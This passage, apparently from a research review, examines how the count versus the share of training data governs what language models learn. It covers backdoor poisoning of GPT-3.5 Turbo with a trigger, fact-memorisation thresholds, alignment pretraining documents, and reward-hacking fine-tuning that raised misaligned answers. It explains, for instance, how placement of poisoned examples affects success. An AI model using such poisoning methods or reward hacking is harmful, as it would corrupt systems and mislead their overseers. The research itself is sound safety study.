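They also trained the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the backdoor's success rate above 80%. Making the dataset 100 times larger therefore raised the required number by a factor of at most 1.8, which would put β below about 0.13. They fitted a formula to these results in which the required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of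 the dataset size.

The number of poisoned examples needed was constant only for a given training recipe. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised it from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training data. Putting them at the end failed when the learning rate had fallen close to zero, and when they came at the beginning, enough clean fine-tuning afterward reduced the attack success rate almost to nothing.

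### Facts below a critical share

Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and measured how many of them a model could memorize. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, in wording that changed every time the model saw it. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence with exactly the right answer.

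These are the results for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies and 32 billion tokens in total:

| Biographies' share of the corpus | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

A larger model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 30% of its training data, but about 80% when they made up 40%.

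This table, like a dose series on a fixed corpus, can't separate share from count. The team therefore kept the share at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times longer, on 512 billion tokens. In this experiment, a higher count did not make up for a lower share. The model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none, while the model in the 45% run recalled 58% after training on each one roughly 450 times.

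Above the threshold, the pattern changed. At shares over 40%, the training time a model needed to reach a given accuracy was linear in 1/share, so halving the share roughly doubled the time. The model therefore needed about the same number of biography tokens at either share, as expected if count is what matters. Below 40%, the required time grew much faster as the share fell, at least exponentially.

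The critical share of biographies in the training data, above which models began to recall them, fell as models grew. The researchers trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters at shares from 10% to 40%. At each share, recall stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then jumped above 60%. The jump came at smaller sizes when the share was higher. They found similar thresholds in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using much smaller sets of biographies.

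The effect also extended beyond memorization, appearing when the team taught models to calculate the slope of a line between two points. One model solved 60% of test problems after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it had learned a general procedure. General behavior could therefore have a threshold too.

### How a model divides its capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model can store a limited amount of information, and training favors whatever most reduces its average prediction error. A rare fact takes up space but seldom helps with prediction, so using that space for patterns in ordinary web text reduces the error more.

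Let M be the model's capacity, r the share of facts in the corpus, and p the probability that a particular fact comes up within the fact text. Suppose the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law, C + A/M^α, where A, C and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then reduces the overall loss by:

- r × p, if the model uses it for facts
- (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1), if the model uses it for web text

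The model leaves the facts out as long as the second value is larger. Setting the two equal gives the critical share, which for small r is approximately:

r_threshold ≈ αA / (p × M^(α+1))

The product r × p is how often one fact appears in the whole corpus, so the threshold for a single fact is a frequency proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The derivation assumes that the model has trained long enough to use its capacity optimally, so further training doesn't help.

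To test the formula, the team trained models on a corpus that included 10,000 biographies, which appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the corpus. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, fairly close to the exponent of 1.283 predicted from the loss on web text.

Because the threshold applies to each fact, removing some facts can help the model learn more of them overall. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost none of its 1.28 million biographies at shares up to 30%. When the team kept only half of them and repeated those more often, the model recalled 37% of the full set. Keeping 62.5% made each biography too rare again, and recall fell back to almost nothing.

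### How both results can be true

The biographies failed at 20% of the corpus, while the poisoned documents worked at 0.00016%. But the 20% was split among 320,000 people, so each person's biography made up about 0.00006% of the corpus. The poisoned documents all taught one simple rule, which had more than twice that share even in the largest corpus. The models trained on them were also far bigger.

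The threshold formula allows a rough comparison. By this estimate, 250 poisoned documents were more than ten times above the threshold in every run, if each document counts as one occurrence and the frequency at which the 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies is extrapolated using the fitted exponent. This applies a law about facts to a different kind of behavior and to larger models, but it suggests that the poisoning experiments were in the range where Gu and colleagues also found that count mattered.

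Growth in model size could also mask an effect of share. If model and corpus both grow tenfold, the formula's fitted exponent implies that the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 14. The number of occurrences needed would then fall by only about 30%, so a threshold that depends on frequency would look like a nearly constant count.

The two cases also differ in how other text competes with the data. The biographies competed with web text for the model's capacity, but no web page contradicted them. Text can compete more directly by showing a different continuation in the same situation. A rare trigger has no such competition because it appears only in the poisoned documents. They remain the only evidence of what follows the trigger, however much clean text the developer adds.

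In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how untargeted corruption, which affects ordinary contexts, damaged a model's predictions of clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poison rate, so it grew gradually. They compared models with equal token budgets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the count or the share of corrupted text was responsible.

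### Whether alignment data has competition

What follows is an inference from these experiments, not something they tested. Suppose a developer adds S tokens about AI systems behaving well to O tokens of ordinary text, and a fraction λ of the ordinary text shows how AI systems behave in similar situations. The added documents' share of the relevant text is:

S / (S + λO)

If λ is zero, this is 100% for a corpus of any size, and only the count should matter. If λ is above zero, the percentage falls as the corpus grows.

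A new control token used as a label seems similar to a backdoor trigger. It has no earlier meaning and appears in no other documents, so adding unlabeled text shouldn't dilute what the model learns about it. But learning the label is harder than learning a trigger, because the model has to learn how acceptable text differs from unacceptable text on every subject. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior needs more data. The comparison also applies only when the label is present. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that training with their labels hardly changed a model's behavior when the labels were absent.

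Documents about AI assistants look more like the second case. Web text contains news about AI, science fiction, chatbot transcripts and arguments about AI risk, and a larger crawl contains more of each. The keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used gives a rough upper limit on λ. It flagged about 50 billion tokens. Their full run added 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, which is about 10% of the flagged and aligned tokens combined. If they had used ten times as much ordinary text, the filter would have flagged about 500 billion tokens, and the same aligned documents would have made up about 1%.

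Their results with filtered models fit this argument, since the same amount of aligned documents worked better on the base model when the filter had removed most of the ordinary text about AI. But filtering also helped without any aligned documents, so it may have had a separate effect.

The 10% may also overstate the competition, because much of the flagged text only mentions AI. Few ordinary pages describe an AI system choosing between obeying its developers and seizing resources, so documents about that choice may have little text to compete with. A developer can also add the documents in a late training stage, where they compete mainly with the other text in that stage.

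The number of documents on each side of a conflict does not necessarily determine which side a model favors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined models trained on contradictory answers to the same questions. When correct answers and random wrong answers were equally frequent, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59% of the time, while much smaller models did no better than chance. A consistent set of alignment documents might likewise influence a model more than a larger but less consistent set of stories about AI.

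A few conflicting examples can affect a model more than a large change in the number of document tokens when the examples are closer to the test situation. Baines and colleagues varied their midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens while keeping the documents' share of that stage at 50%. Across this range, changing a small part of the fine-tuning data generally affected the model's choices more than large changes in the number of document tokens. The effect worked in both directions. Models trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time, but 46% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored the charter.

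Limited capacity is less likely to keep a model from learning values. Tice and colleagues had thousands of documents for each scenario, and nearly all of them support one general rule, that AI systems act responsibly, so that rule appears much more often than any one biography. Detailed guidance is more at risk, because a developer who divides a fixed number of tokens among thousands of narrow rules could leave each rule too rare for a small model to learn.

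### Adding clean data to a fixed set of examples

One way to test the competing-text argument is to keep the intervention data fixed and add either related or unrelated text. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for several traits in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned models, mostly by training a small set of added parameters, so their results may not carry over to pretraining.

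In one experiment, a model instructed to speak only German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With these lists added, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The effect was much stronger even though the count of German-instructed lists stayed the same and their share fell from 100% to about 5%. Training longer on the original lists alone did not produce this effect.

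The same thing happened with a persona. After training on 600 outdated bird names, again requested by Michael, the model talked like someone from the 19th century only 8% of the time when Michael asked. Adding 20,000 modern bird names requested by other users raised that rate to 72%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the original data, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which one goes with the trait. Examples of the same task without the name or the trait make the name the better explanation. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that the name brings out is:

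L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the trait with the name; a is much smaller than c. As similar clean data increases, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on n_p. With unrelated clean data, q is zero and L stays near zero.

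The experiments mostly agree with this. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed at least about 500 of Michael's lists to learn the trait. When general instruction data replaced all the clean lists, the model never answered in German. The formula does not cover one result. When there were very few of Michael's lists, adding more clean data weakened the trait again once the average batch contained less than one of Michael's lists.

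The team also tested misalignment, using examples of reward hacking with a system prompt that asked for it. The dataset always had 970 examples. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when all the examples were reward hacking and 15.7% when only 20% were. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at about the untrained model's 4%. Reducing both the count and the share of reward-hacking examples therefore increased misalignment, but only with the prompt that asked for reward hacking.

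These results concern traits tied to a trigger, but alignment documents are meant to work without one. Traits without a trigger can be easier to dilute. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on traits passed on through unrelated data. In that work, the transfer almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait.

The attribution argument suggests that alignment data carries a risk that neither count nor share captures. If ordinary text shows AI systems behaving badly and the synthetic documents show them behaving well, a model could link the good behavior to whatever sets those documents apart, such as their style or format. More ordinary text about AI would then make the distinction clearer. The model might still behave well on test questions that resemble the synthetic documents but less well elsewhere.
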